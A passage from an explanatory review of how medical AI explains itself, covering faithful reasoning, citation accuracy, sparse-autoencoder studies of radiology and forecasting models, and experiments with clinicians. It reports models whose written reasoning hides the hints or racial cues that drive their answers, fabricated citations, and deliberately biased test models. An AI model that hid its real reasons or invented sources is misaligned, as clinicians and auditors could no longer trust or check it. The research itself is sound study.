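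The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Exam questions usually contain redundant findings, and Afolabi and colleagues removed only one phrase at a time. They also found that removing a phrase corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, as if the stated reasons had been hindering the models. They consider this likely, though not definitive, evidence of unfaithful reasoning. But the correction rate is based on only the 8 to 14 questions that each model originally got wrong, and average accuracy fell slightly when phrases were removed. Removing several phrases at once, as the better deletion tests do, would be more informative.

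One older weakness had almost disappeared. When every worked example in the prompt had its correct answer in position B, the models wrongly chose B on the test question in only 1 or 2 per cent of cases. No explanation mentioned answer position, but this omission was unimportant because position had hardly any influence.

Other evaluations measure whether medical reasoning is correct, which is useful but doesn't show whether the model actually used that reasoning. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* counts how many of the steps that experts consider necessary appear in the model's reasoning. Mesinovic and colleagues suggest a "faithfulness metric" that might check whether a model's reasons for recommending a blood pressure drug agree with clinical guidelines. A model could score perfectly on either measure by reproducing the textbook argument for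 a drug it had chosen because of a hint.

### How training affects written reasoning

Training can weaken the link between what a model does and what it writes. According to Young, the Anthropic researchers found that using reinforcement learning to reward models for their answers made their written reasoning only modestly more faithful, and the improvement levelled off. When the training led models to rely on hints more often, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so it did not favour reasoning that disclosed where the answer came from.

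A well-meaning medical software company could also remove a warning sign from a model's reasoning. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) describes a hypothetical model whose recommendations look appropriate individually but, across many patients, depend on insurance status or postcode. If the developer penalized every mention of insurance in the reasoning, the model would stop mentioning it but might still base recommendations on it. An auditor could no longer detect this by reading the reasoning, but could still find it by changing only the insurance status in a set of invented patients and comparing the recommendations.

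Massachusetts General Hospital has more confidence in a model's written reasoning on hard cases, because the model may be unable to solve them without writing down intermediate steps. A model can recognize an obvious abnormality on an X-ray without writing any steps, and any it does write are a learned habit that could disappear in the next version. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

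### Whether citations support the answer

A developer can give the reader sources to check instead of trying to reconstruct the model's reasons. Liu and colleagues argue that this is usually the better way to explain generative AI output. They want software to link each statement, where feasible, to a dated document or an entry in the record, and to distinguish retrieved text from the model's synthesis. If the sources are insufficient, the model should decline to answer or ask for more information.

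The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches guidelines, papers or patient notes for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer that refers to those passages. Without retrieval, a model generates references in the same way as any other text, so it can cite a paper that does not exist, with a plausible author, journal and year.

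A reader has to establish whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the decision at hand. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates these questions and notes that a list of references often answers only the first, and sometimes none of them.

Invented sources were very common in early chatbots. *Prompt matters*, published in 2024, checked 254 citations in answers about Peyronie's disease, a condition of the penis. Reviewers found that 108 were appropriate, 101 were to sources that did not exist, and 28 were to real sources that lacked the cited information. More recent models still make such errors. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, published in May 2026, could fully verify about 62 per cent of the journal articles that GPT-5 cited in one test condition, but only 36 per cent of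 the books. Books are also harder to check for a busy doctor, who may not have a copy.

In the largest of these studies, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system called SourceCheckup to test whether the sources a model cites support its claims. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), describes the steps. A language model writes a question based on a medical text, and the model under test answers it in two or three sentences with links to its sources. Another prompt splits the answer into separate medical facts, leaving out disclaimers. Finally, a language model compares each fact with the cited source and records whether the source contains it.

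Wu and colleagues tested whether the sources cited by seven models supported their answers, using 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50 and 90 per cent of answers, and some sources contradicted the answer. GPT-4o did better with web search, but about 30 per cent of its statements were still unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Doctors independently confirmed the results.

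The figures for whole answers look worse than those for single statements because an answer fails if even one of its statements is unsupported. If statements failed independently, an answer with three statements would pass only 34 per cent of the time. More than half of GPT-4o's answers passed, so unless they were very short, its unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them. A doctor who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to check the others in the same answer.

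An unsupported statement can still be true, and a source can support only part of a claim. Reviewers in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* used a middle category for sources that support only the broader topic or some of the claims attributed to them. Partial support is probably the hardest kind of error to notice. A real guideline on blood clots looks convincing when cited for a recommended dose, even if it never mentions that dose.

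Better software can reduce these errors. *MedCite* (2025) retrieves sources in several passes and increased both the share of citations that were correct and the share of claims that had the citations they needed. Its automatic scores also agreed well with medical experts' judgements, which matters because checking by hand is slow. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, people took between 10 minutes and an hour to evaluate and fact-check a model's answers for each review. A doctor with a few minutes per patient cannot check every answer this way, but she can check a single claim that the decision depends on.

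### What a sound citation leaves out

A citation may reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* compares three ways of producing answers with references to a patient's notes. The model can cite sentences as it writes, answer first and add citations in a separate step, or answer using only a set of sentences supplied in advance. Citations added after the answer is written cannot have influenced it, though they may still point to sentences that support it.

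Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, criticize systems that attach evidence after the reasoning is done. In their design, the software retrieves the sources first, restricts the model to reasoning from them, and keeps a tamper-evident log of each step. After an accident, an investigator could use the log to establish which guideline, and which version of it, the model had received. But Alu and Oluwadare have not built the system, and the restriction would be hard to enforce. The model can still draw on what it learned in training, and the log does not show whether a particular sentence came from that or from the guidelines. Removing a guideline and repeating the question several times would give some indication of whether the sentence depended on it.

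Liu and colleagues are largely right to prefer sources for a clinician checking one answer. A SHAP score of 0.17 for surgery gives her nothing to look up, but a link lets her read the line in the notes that records the knee replacement, even if the model reached its answer for some other reason.

Citations help her much less with omissions. If the model overlooks the operation and answers "pneumonia", it can cite an excellent source for every sentence about pneumonia. SourceCheckup would find nothing wrong, because the answer contains no statement about the clot to check. She would have to notice the omission herself, from the notes or the patient.

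The sources are even less useful to the engineer who has to repair the fault. They support what the model wrote about pneumonia but do not show why the operation had no effect on the answer. An attribution method that passes the deletion and randomisation tests could confirm that the model gave the operation almost no weight. To find out why, the engineer would have to examine what happens inside the network between the notes and the answer.

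## Studies of the internal workings of medical generative models

An engineer who wants to know why a model ignored the knee replacement can record the numbers the network calculates between reading the notes and giving the answer. MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports, represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and revises the list in each of its 32 layers. The engineer can read every number, but few mean anything alone. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one neuron's activity may depend on many seemingly unrelated features, because a feature more plausibly corresponds to a pattern across many neurons than to a single one.

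The usual explanation is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so each concept gets a direction in activation space and these directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the computation inside a network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats heat maps and written rationales only as clues, because a mechanistic explanation must combine observation with causal tests.

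### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that splits the model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, set out the basic version. An encoder turns the activity $x$ into a longer list of feature values $h$, and a decoder rebuilds the activity from them:

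$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder learns the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ by minimizing

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training usually fixes the length of these columns, since the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the second term by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the columns to match.

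Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and the decoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activity exactly by giving the first two features the values 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ, or by giving the third feature the value 5, at a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the single feature. If that feature is active whenever a patient has had a recent operation, the engineer has found a sign of the operation that neither number would have revealed on its own.

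The autoencoder's features come without labels, and there are thousands of them, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. Abdulaal and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the radiologists' reports on the ten images that activated a feature most strongly and asked what the reports had in common. In one example, Claude's answer was an enlarged heart together with abnormalities of the aorta, the body's main artery. Only five of the ten reports mentioned both, and two mentioned neither, so a label can be more precise than the evidence supports.

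To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers change its value and let the model continue. They can set the feature to zero, or steer the model by adding the feature's direction $d_i$ to the activity:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

If adding a "recent surgery" feature changes the model's answer from pneumonia to a clot, the feature can influence the diagnosis. But if removing it changes nothing, the model may still be using information about the surgery from other features. The same redundancy complicates deletion tests on a patient's record.

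### Radiology report generators

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of MAIRA-2, using 158,555 examples from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. GPT-4o labelled each feature from 50 examples. To score a label, a language model used it to predict whether the feature would be active in up to 200 other examples, about half of which activated it. The score was F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of predicted activations that are real) with recall $R$ (the share of real activations that the label predicts):

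$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Only 288 features, or 1.8 per cent, scored above 0.75, and 46 per cent scored below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. Even a score above 0.5 is easy to reach, because a label vague enough to seem to fit every example would score 0.67. The highest-scoring labels were specific. One feature responded to the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96), and another to the word "however" when it introduced a possible problem (0.93).

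The other features may still be meaningful. GPT-4o received only text, because the researchers doubted that it could read X-rays, so it may have mislabelled features that respond to the image. But an engineer inspecting MAIRA-2 with this dictionary would have reliable labels for fewer than one feature in fifty.

Bouzid and colleagues then steered the model with some of its best-labelled features on 7,906 cases, and a language model judged how the reports changed. Even the most successful feature changed its intended subject and nothing else in only 11.3 per cent of cases. Adding the feature for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) changed both the intended subject and something else in 27.4 per cent of cases. Across all features, nothing changed in about 35 per cent of cases. No change is the correct result in some of these, such as when the report already describes an effusion.

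The unintended changes are more worrying. One feature's label concerned telephoning urgent findings to a doctor. When the researchers strengthened this feature, one report described a small collapsed lung and fluid on the left side, neither of which was in the original, and still did not mention a telephone call. The experiment does not show whether the label is wrong, the feature mixes several concepts, or the feature was strengthened too much for this report.

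Abdulaal and colleagues built SAE-Rad, which uses features to write the report rather than to explain a finished one. An image encoder summarizes each X-ray as 768 numbers, and an autoencoder trained on 239,931 images represents that summary using a set of 49,152 possible features, about 14 of which are active for a typical image. Claude then combines the labels of the active features into a report. A radiologist who doubts a sentence could in principle trace it to a feature and look at the images that activate that feature most.

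On a measure of how well reports identify 14 common findings, SAE-Rad scored 34.3, above CheXagent, an open report generator (22.5), but below MAIRA-2 (41.6). In a blinded study, one trainee radiologist corrected 30 reports on ten X-rays. The trainee edited or deleted 76 per cent of SAE-Rad's sentences and 84 per cent of CheXagent's, and found three clinically significant errors in SAE-Rad's reports and eight in CheXagent's. With one reader and ten X-rays, these differences could easily be due to chance. Neither system came close to writing reports that a hospital could use unedited.

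Abdulaal and colleagues overstate their case when they call their system "verifiably faithful" to the image encoder. The features account for 84 per cent of the variation in the encoder's output, and the rest never reaches the report. Claude can also misdescribe a feature or combine the labels badly. To test the features causally, the researchers trained an image generator to show how an image changes when a feature's value changes. Adding and removing the pacemaker feature made a pacemaker appear and disappear, and a feature for an enlarged heart also behaved as expected, but these two examples are little evidence about the other 49,150 features.

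In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) chose features in three report generators by their effects instead of their labels. They switched off about 500 features in each of four layers, one at a time, and counted how the errors in 100 reports changed. They then set the harmful features to zero and doubled the helpful ones while the models wrote new reports. A combined quality score rose by 5.4 per cent for RadVLM, 7.2 per cent for LLaVA-Rad and 17 per cent for CheXOne.

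RadVLM's significant errors nevertheless rose from 15,379 to 16,014 across 3,314 test reports. It missed 654 fewer findings but reported 1,112 more false ones, about one extra for every three reports. The main score improved because a recovered finding counts twice, as a new match and as one fewer error, while a false finding counts only once. A hospital that looked only at this score would not have known about the extra false findings. Some of the "false" findings may be real, since the automatic grader compares each report with a radiologist's, and radiologists leave things out. On a second dataset, total errors fell by 713.

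The screening also showed why this trade-off is hard to avoid. In one layer, switching off any of 80 features reduced false findings but increased missed ones, and there was no single "hallucination" feature to remove. The harmful features also differed between the three models much more than the helpful ones did, so engineers would have to repeat the search for each model.

### A patient's race inside a language model

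In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for features linked to race in two small open models from Google, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They ran discharge summaries of Black and white patients through the models and found the features that best predicted the patient's race, although only 4.3 per cent of the notes stated it. In both models, the best predictor was a feature that responded to phrases such as "African American" and also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

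The existing labels for these autoencoders' features came from general text and were often misleading in medicine. A feature labelled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements, and one labelled as highway development responded to terms about blood flow, such as "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace relabelled the features using clinical notes. A label's accuracy therefore depends on the text used to write it, and a hospital with different patients or a different style of notes may need new labels.

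Next, they strengthened the race feature while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason, which adds to the evidence that written reasoning can omit a real cause. Because the intervention was strong, these figures show that the feature can influence the answer but don't measure how much race influences it in ordinary use.

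Suppressing the feature worked fairly well on a simple task, in which Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black.

| Condition | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Race feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

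Suppressing race features barely helped on realistic tasks. The researchers gave the models pairs of notes or scenarios that differed only in the patient's stated race, asked about a diagnosis or the need for pain relief, and measured the gap in the log-odds of answering "yes". All five combinations of model and task showed a gap, though on pain relief the smaller model favoured Black patients. Setting seven to nine race features to zero left three of the five gaps unchanged.

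The gap was largest for fibroids, at 0.51, which means the odds of a "yes" were about 1.7 times as high for the Black version of a patient. Removing the race features lowered this ratio only to about 1.6. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests, although it overcorrected in the test about cocaine.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the representation of race may be more dispersed in realistic tasks and entangled with medical concepts, so removing it would also remove information the model needs. If so, an engineer could suppress every feature with a racial label, find almost no effect, and wrongly conclude that the model ignores race. The researchers could expose the bias without looking inside the model, by changing the race in the notes. Examining the model's internals also revealed the links with prison and cocaine, which an outside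 tester might not have thought to check. Both Gemma models are small and old by current standards, but the researchers found similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model.

### Delphi-2M and the prediction of future illness

Delphi-2M is easier to examine than a chatbot because it has only 2.2 million parameters and its tokens are diagnoses instead of words. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues describe it in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (*Nature*, 2025). They adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to read a person's first diagnosis of each disease in order, along with sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. The model uses the person's age at each event in place of a word's position in the text. They also added "no event" tokens, on average one every five years, so the model could update its forecast during long healthy periods.

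From this history, Delphi-2M estimates a rate $r_j$ for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. It treats the waiting time as exponential, so for as long as the rates stay constant,

$$P(\text{next event is } j) = \frac{r_j}{\sum_k r_k}, \qquad \text{average wait} = \frac{1}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Suppose a woman's yearly rates are 0.01 for a clot in the lung, 0.04 for pneumonia and 0.15 for everything else combined (invented figures). The total is 0.20, so the average wait for the next event is five years, and the chance that the clot comes first is 5 per cent. The software can draw an event and a time from these rates, add them to her history and repeat this to generate a possible future. These rates are meant to be medical risks, unlike a chatbot's word probabilities.

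Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested it on another 100,639. Its average AUC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and about 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. The predicted rates closely matched the observed number of cases. The model was about as accurate as the scores doctors use for heart disease and dementia, but worse at predicting diabetes than HbA1c, a single blood test. Without retraining, its average AUC was 0.67 on 1.93 million Danes, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on later British data.

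Delphi-2M's generated futures are much less reliable for predicting which illness a person will get next than for estimating how much illness a group will have. In the first year after age 60, about 17 per cent of the generated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12 to 13 per cent for a forecast based on age and sex alone. Twenty years later, fewer than 14 per cent were correct.

To explain the predictions, the researchers first mapped the lists of numbers that the model uses to represent diseases. Diseases of the same kind mostly lay close together, although nobody had given the model doctors' classifications. Both types of diabetes lay near the eye and nerve damage they cause, and heart attacks and septicaemia (blood poisoning) lay near the point representing death.

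They also calculated Shapley values for past diagnoses. In one participant, a series of digestive diseases raised the estimated risk of pancreatic cancer 19-fold, and the cancer diagnosis then raised the estimated death rate almost ten thousandfold. Across many participants, a cancer diagnosis raised the estimated death rate for years, but the effect of septicaemia soon faded. A conventional survival analysis gave the same result, so this explanation has some support from outside the model.

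The analysis also exposed faults in the data. UK Biobank combines hospital records, family doctors' records and patients' own reports, but not every source is available for every participant. Delphi-2M learned the pattern of these gaps, so for diseases recorded only in hospitals, it predicted rates ten times higher on average in people who already had another hospital record. The predicted rate of septicaemia, which hospitals diagnosed in 93 per cent of cases, was eight times higher in these people.

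Some of this is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But the missing records probably explain part of it, so a patient whose hospital records are missing could look healthier than he is. The X-ray networks described earlier similarly used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The Danish test was unlikely to reveal this problem, because the Danish diagnoses came mainly from hospital registers.

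Recruitment also distorted the data. Participants had to survive until they joined, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no earlier deaths and too few cases of deadly diseases. They were also whiter, richer and better educated than the British population. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the links between diseases as causes that doctors could act on, and Nature Asia reports their view that Delphi-2M should not directly guide medical decisions without further validation.

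Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, applied sparse autoencoders to a related model trained on the same British study. This two-layer model fills in hidden diagnoses anywhere in a patient's history and does not generate futures. Its features are not those of Delphi-2M. They catalogued 7,712 features and compared each one's activity with what would be expected from its diagnoses. For example, a feature for acid reflux was active almost only in patients who also had an inflamed stomach or duodenum. If the feature had simply followed reflux, these patients would have accounted for 31 per cent of its activity.

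Another feature responded to illnesses dated 1 July. Almost all were self-reported, and the date was probably a placeholder for an unknown day. The feature switched off every time the researchers moved these events to 15 June, and it switched on in 91 per cent of cases when they moved other events to 1 July. A doctor who noticed only the dates might have looked for a summer illness.

### Why these methods cannot yet verify a model

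Verifying a model requires a complete explanation of how it works, because an important fault may lie in the part that nobody has explained. The autoencoders in *TRAIL-UKB* reproduced more than 99.7 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. But when Antal and colleagues replaced the second layer's activity with the reconstruction, the model's top prediction changed at 1.9 per cent of positions, or 190 in every 10,000. A hospital that accepts at most one fatal error in 10,000 cases could not rule out such an error by studying the reconstruction. Most of MAIRA-2's features do not even have a reliable label.

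The features also depend on the training run. Antal and colleagues trained their autoencoders three times on the same model, and only 53 per cent of the well-supported features appeared in at least two of the runs. Features for a single diagnosis recurred more often than features for combinations of diseases. The combination features would be more useful, because a doctor could find the effect of one diagnosis by deleting it from the record. If nearly half of the features can change while the model stays the same, a regulator cannot treat a list of them as a fixed description of the model. Updating the model would also require a new list.

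Causal tests on clinical tasks are still scarce. Steering can show that a feature is able to change a report, but a regulator needs to know whether it does so in ordinary use, in which patients and with what harm. The radiology studies relied largely on automatic graders, and in the race study, success on a simple task did not carry over to realistic ones. In a convincing test, engineers would suppress a feature in a frozen model and run the model on realistic cases they had not used to find the feature. Clinicians would then count the errors that the suppression prevented and those it caused.

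Outsiders cannot run such a test on a closed commercial model because it requires access to the model's internal activity. All the models in these studies had open weights or belonged to the researchers. A vendor could run the test itself or give an inspector access, but there is no agreed pass mark for the inspector to use. Bouzid and colleagues treated an F1 above 0.75 as interpretable, and Antal and colleagues used a different measure, but neither measure shows how many patients a model would harm.

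Internal studies also cannot yet justify pooling test cases from different groups of patients to reduce testing, as described earlier. In the race study, the models still treated Black and white patients differently after the researchers had removed every race feature they could identify.

For now, internal studies are most useful for suggesting which tests to run on a model's inputs and outputs. If a study finds that a forecasting model responds to hospital records, an engineer can delete those records from a thousand patient histories and measure how far the predicted risks fall. She can do this even with a closed model, and the result does not depend on whether anyone labelled the model's internal features correctly.

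## Interviews and experiments on how clinicians use explanations

A doctor treating a breathless patient has a few minutes to decide whether to act on a model's single answer, which may come with reasons or sources. She cannot delete records from a thousand patient histories to see what the model responds to. When researchers interviewed clinicians about what would help them decide, the clinicians described careful checking, but in experiments where some of the advice was wrong, clinicians often accepted the wrong advice. Explanations did not reliably prevent this.

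### What clinicians say they want

For *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), Röber, Goedhart and Birbil interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, in fields from general practice to surgery. Each saw three explanations of a risk prediction: SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and a short list of weighted rules. Most preferred the scores because they could take them in at a glance. Some distrusted the scores for the same reason, and one found them almost "not believable" for complex decisions. Counterfactuals took longer to understand, and one clinician objected that they shift attention from the current patient to other people. Rules made a prediction more believable, but two clinicians thought a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot.

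Much of the information these clinicians wanted went beyond explanations of individual outputs. About half of them brought up the model's background without being asked, including its training data and how the developers had validated it. They also wanted to know how certain each prediction was. Three of the eight who discussed trust said that it comes automatically once a device has passed testing and certification, as it does with laboratory equipment. This is close to the view, described earlier, that trust should rest on reliability. But one clinician distinguished trust from responsibility, and asked how a doctor could feel comfortable being responsible for a decision that was "not your own thought".

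Those interviews were about models that make predictions from structured records. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) asked 17 German doctors training in general practice about language models. Eight used AI daily and seven several times a week, mostly through free apps on their own devices. Fourteen used it for ideas, such as diseases they had not thought of. Nine used it to confirm a view they had already formed, partly because a trainee in a small practice often has no senior doctor nearby to ask.

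The trainees described several ways of checking an answer:

| Way of checking | Trainees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Compare it with guidelines or another standard source | 12 |
| Judge it from their own medical knowledge | 9 |
| Open the sources the model cites | 6 |
| Question the model further | 6 |
| Discard the answer if a contradiction remains | 4 |

Trainees most often check the model by looking the matter up in a source they already trust, which does not depend on the model's explanation. Questioning the model is the weakest check, because its reply may not be faithful. Trainees' own knowledge is a poor check in unfamiliar cases, where they most need help. One trainee said that noticing a mistake takes "a certain amount of knowledge".

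Twelve trainees had come across AI hallucinations, often invented references. Nine thought that AI could create a false sense of security, for example by agreeing with an idea they already had. But Dreher and colleagues did not observe anyone at work, so the interviews cannot show how often trainees consult guidelines when they are busy.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) recorded what clinicians looked at. Sixteen clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics used AICare, which plots a patient's changing risk, lists the most influential factors and adds a recommendation from a language model. In the 12 usable screen recordings, the nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the three juniors. They also moved more often between the patient's history and current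 results. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the seniors were testing the model's logic, while the juniors used the display to organize their own analysis. The evidence for this difference is at most suggestive, because the recordings included only three juniors.

The clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence when they used AICare. The researchers could compare accuracy for eight of them, whose share of correct risk assessments rose from 62.5 to 72.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Greater confidence is desirable only if accuracy also rises, and testing whether it does requires larger experiments in which researchers know which advice is wrong.

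### Three formats of advice for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format of an explanation affects how well radiologists diagnose. In the study, 101 radiologists in the United States assessed the same 20 cases (2,020 assessments in total). Each case had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words, with no upper time limit.

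The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. The first group, of 24, received no advice. Another 24 saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, with no explanation or only a brief one. Thirty saw a ranked list of GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. The remaining 23 saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

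| Advice | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | Agreed when GPT-4 was right | Agreed when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Written reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The last two columns show ranges because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases with correct and incorrect GPT-4 explanations separately. For the ranked list, the agreement figures refer to the first diagnosis. The full list contained the right diagnosis in 80 per cent of cases.

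Written reasoning was the only format that clearly improved on having no advice, with a benefit whose 95 per cent confidence interval was 5.3 to 19.2 points. It also improved on a diagnosis alone by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2), though the true advantage could be close to zero. The radiologists rated the formats as about equally helpful, which is a reason not to choose a format by clinicians' preferences.

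### Whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors

Spitzer and colleagues think written reasoning helped because radiologists could use it to judge when to follow GPT-4 and when to override it. But radiologists rejected wrong advice about as often when GPT-4 gave a diagnosis with hardly any explanation as when it gave its reasoning, so the reasoning did not make errors easier to catch. The lists were unusually misleading, and radiologists followed wrong ones more than twice as often as wrong reasoning.

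Part of the benefit came from better advice. When GPT-4 had to write out its reasoning, it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. The effect on the radiologists follows from a simple formula for their accuracy:

$$A = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

Here $a$ is the share of cases in which the model is right, $r$ is the radiologists' accuracy in those cases, and $w$ is their accuracy in the others. Suppose $r$ is 0.9 and $w$ is 0.3 (the second figure is invented). Raising $a$ from 0.75 to 0.80 then raises the radiologists' accuracy from 75 to 78 per cent, even if they treat the advice as before. One extra correct case in 20 can add at most 5 points, so it could explain a large part of the 7.2-point advantage, but not all of it.

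Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. First, they fitted a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with written reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. Second, they looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were both correct in all three formats, or both incorrect in all three. In these cases, radiologists were right 94.0 per cent of the time with written reasoning, 95.8 per cent with the list and 89.6 per cent with the bare diagnosis, and written reasoning had no significant benefit.

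The researchers point out that this comparison discards the cases in which the advice made the most difference. It also provides little evidence about whether radiologists catch the model's errors. The percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them, since radiologists in every assisted group scored so highly. The comparison does suggest that a ranked list does no harm when the model is right.

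When the diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it in 90.8 per cent of cases if the reasoning was correct and 94.0 per cent if it contained errors. This suggests that they were not checking the reasoning step by step, but does not prove it, because a radiologist might notice a faulty step and still accept a diagnosis she knows to be right. The result fits an earlier experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues which, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), found that explanations from language models made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

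When another analysis adjusted for the time radiologists took and for the length of the advice and of their answers, the advantage of written reasoning over the bare diagnosis shrank to 2.5 points. That adjustment may go too far, because detailed reasoning needs more words than a bare diagnosis. The reasoning averaged 189 words and the bare diagnosis 63.

The evidence on wrong advice is also limited. GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases when it gave written reasoning and five when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, the top diagnosis was wrong in seven. The sets of cases differ, so some of the wrong diagnoses may have been more tempting than others. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists benefit when a model reasons before it answers, but weak evidence that they benefit by finding mistakes in what it wrote.

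The results for correct advice gave little support to the earlier argument that doctors will reject good advice from a model whose reasons they cannot see. When the diagnosis and any accompanying explanation were both right, radiologists agreed with a diagnosis given without an explanation 90.1 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as with one given with full reasoning.

Doctors sometimes fail to use good advice, even from a model they can question. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. GPT-4 alone also outperformed all four groups of radiologists in Spitzer and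 colleagues' experiment, so a radiologist who copied every diagnosis in the written reasoning would have done better than her group's average.

### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was to be the cause.

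The clinicians assessed two patients without help and were right 73.0 per cent of the time. They then assessed six patients with predictions from a model. For three of the six, the predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one of these models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also received heat maps of the X-rays, which for a biased model could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

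| Model's predictions | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps reduced the damage from biased predictions by 2.3 points before rounding (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not statistically significant. The maps might have prevented more than half of the damage or slightly increased it, but they are very unlikely to have prevented all of it.

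Based on these averages, the benefit of the standard predictions without heat maps would disappear if about 20 per cent of patients received biased predictions instead. With heat maps, that share would be about 33 per cent. Both estimates are rough because the figures behind them are imprecise, but a hospital that does not know how often its model is biased cannot tell whether the model helps.

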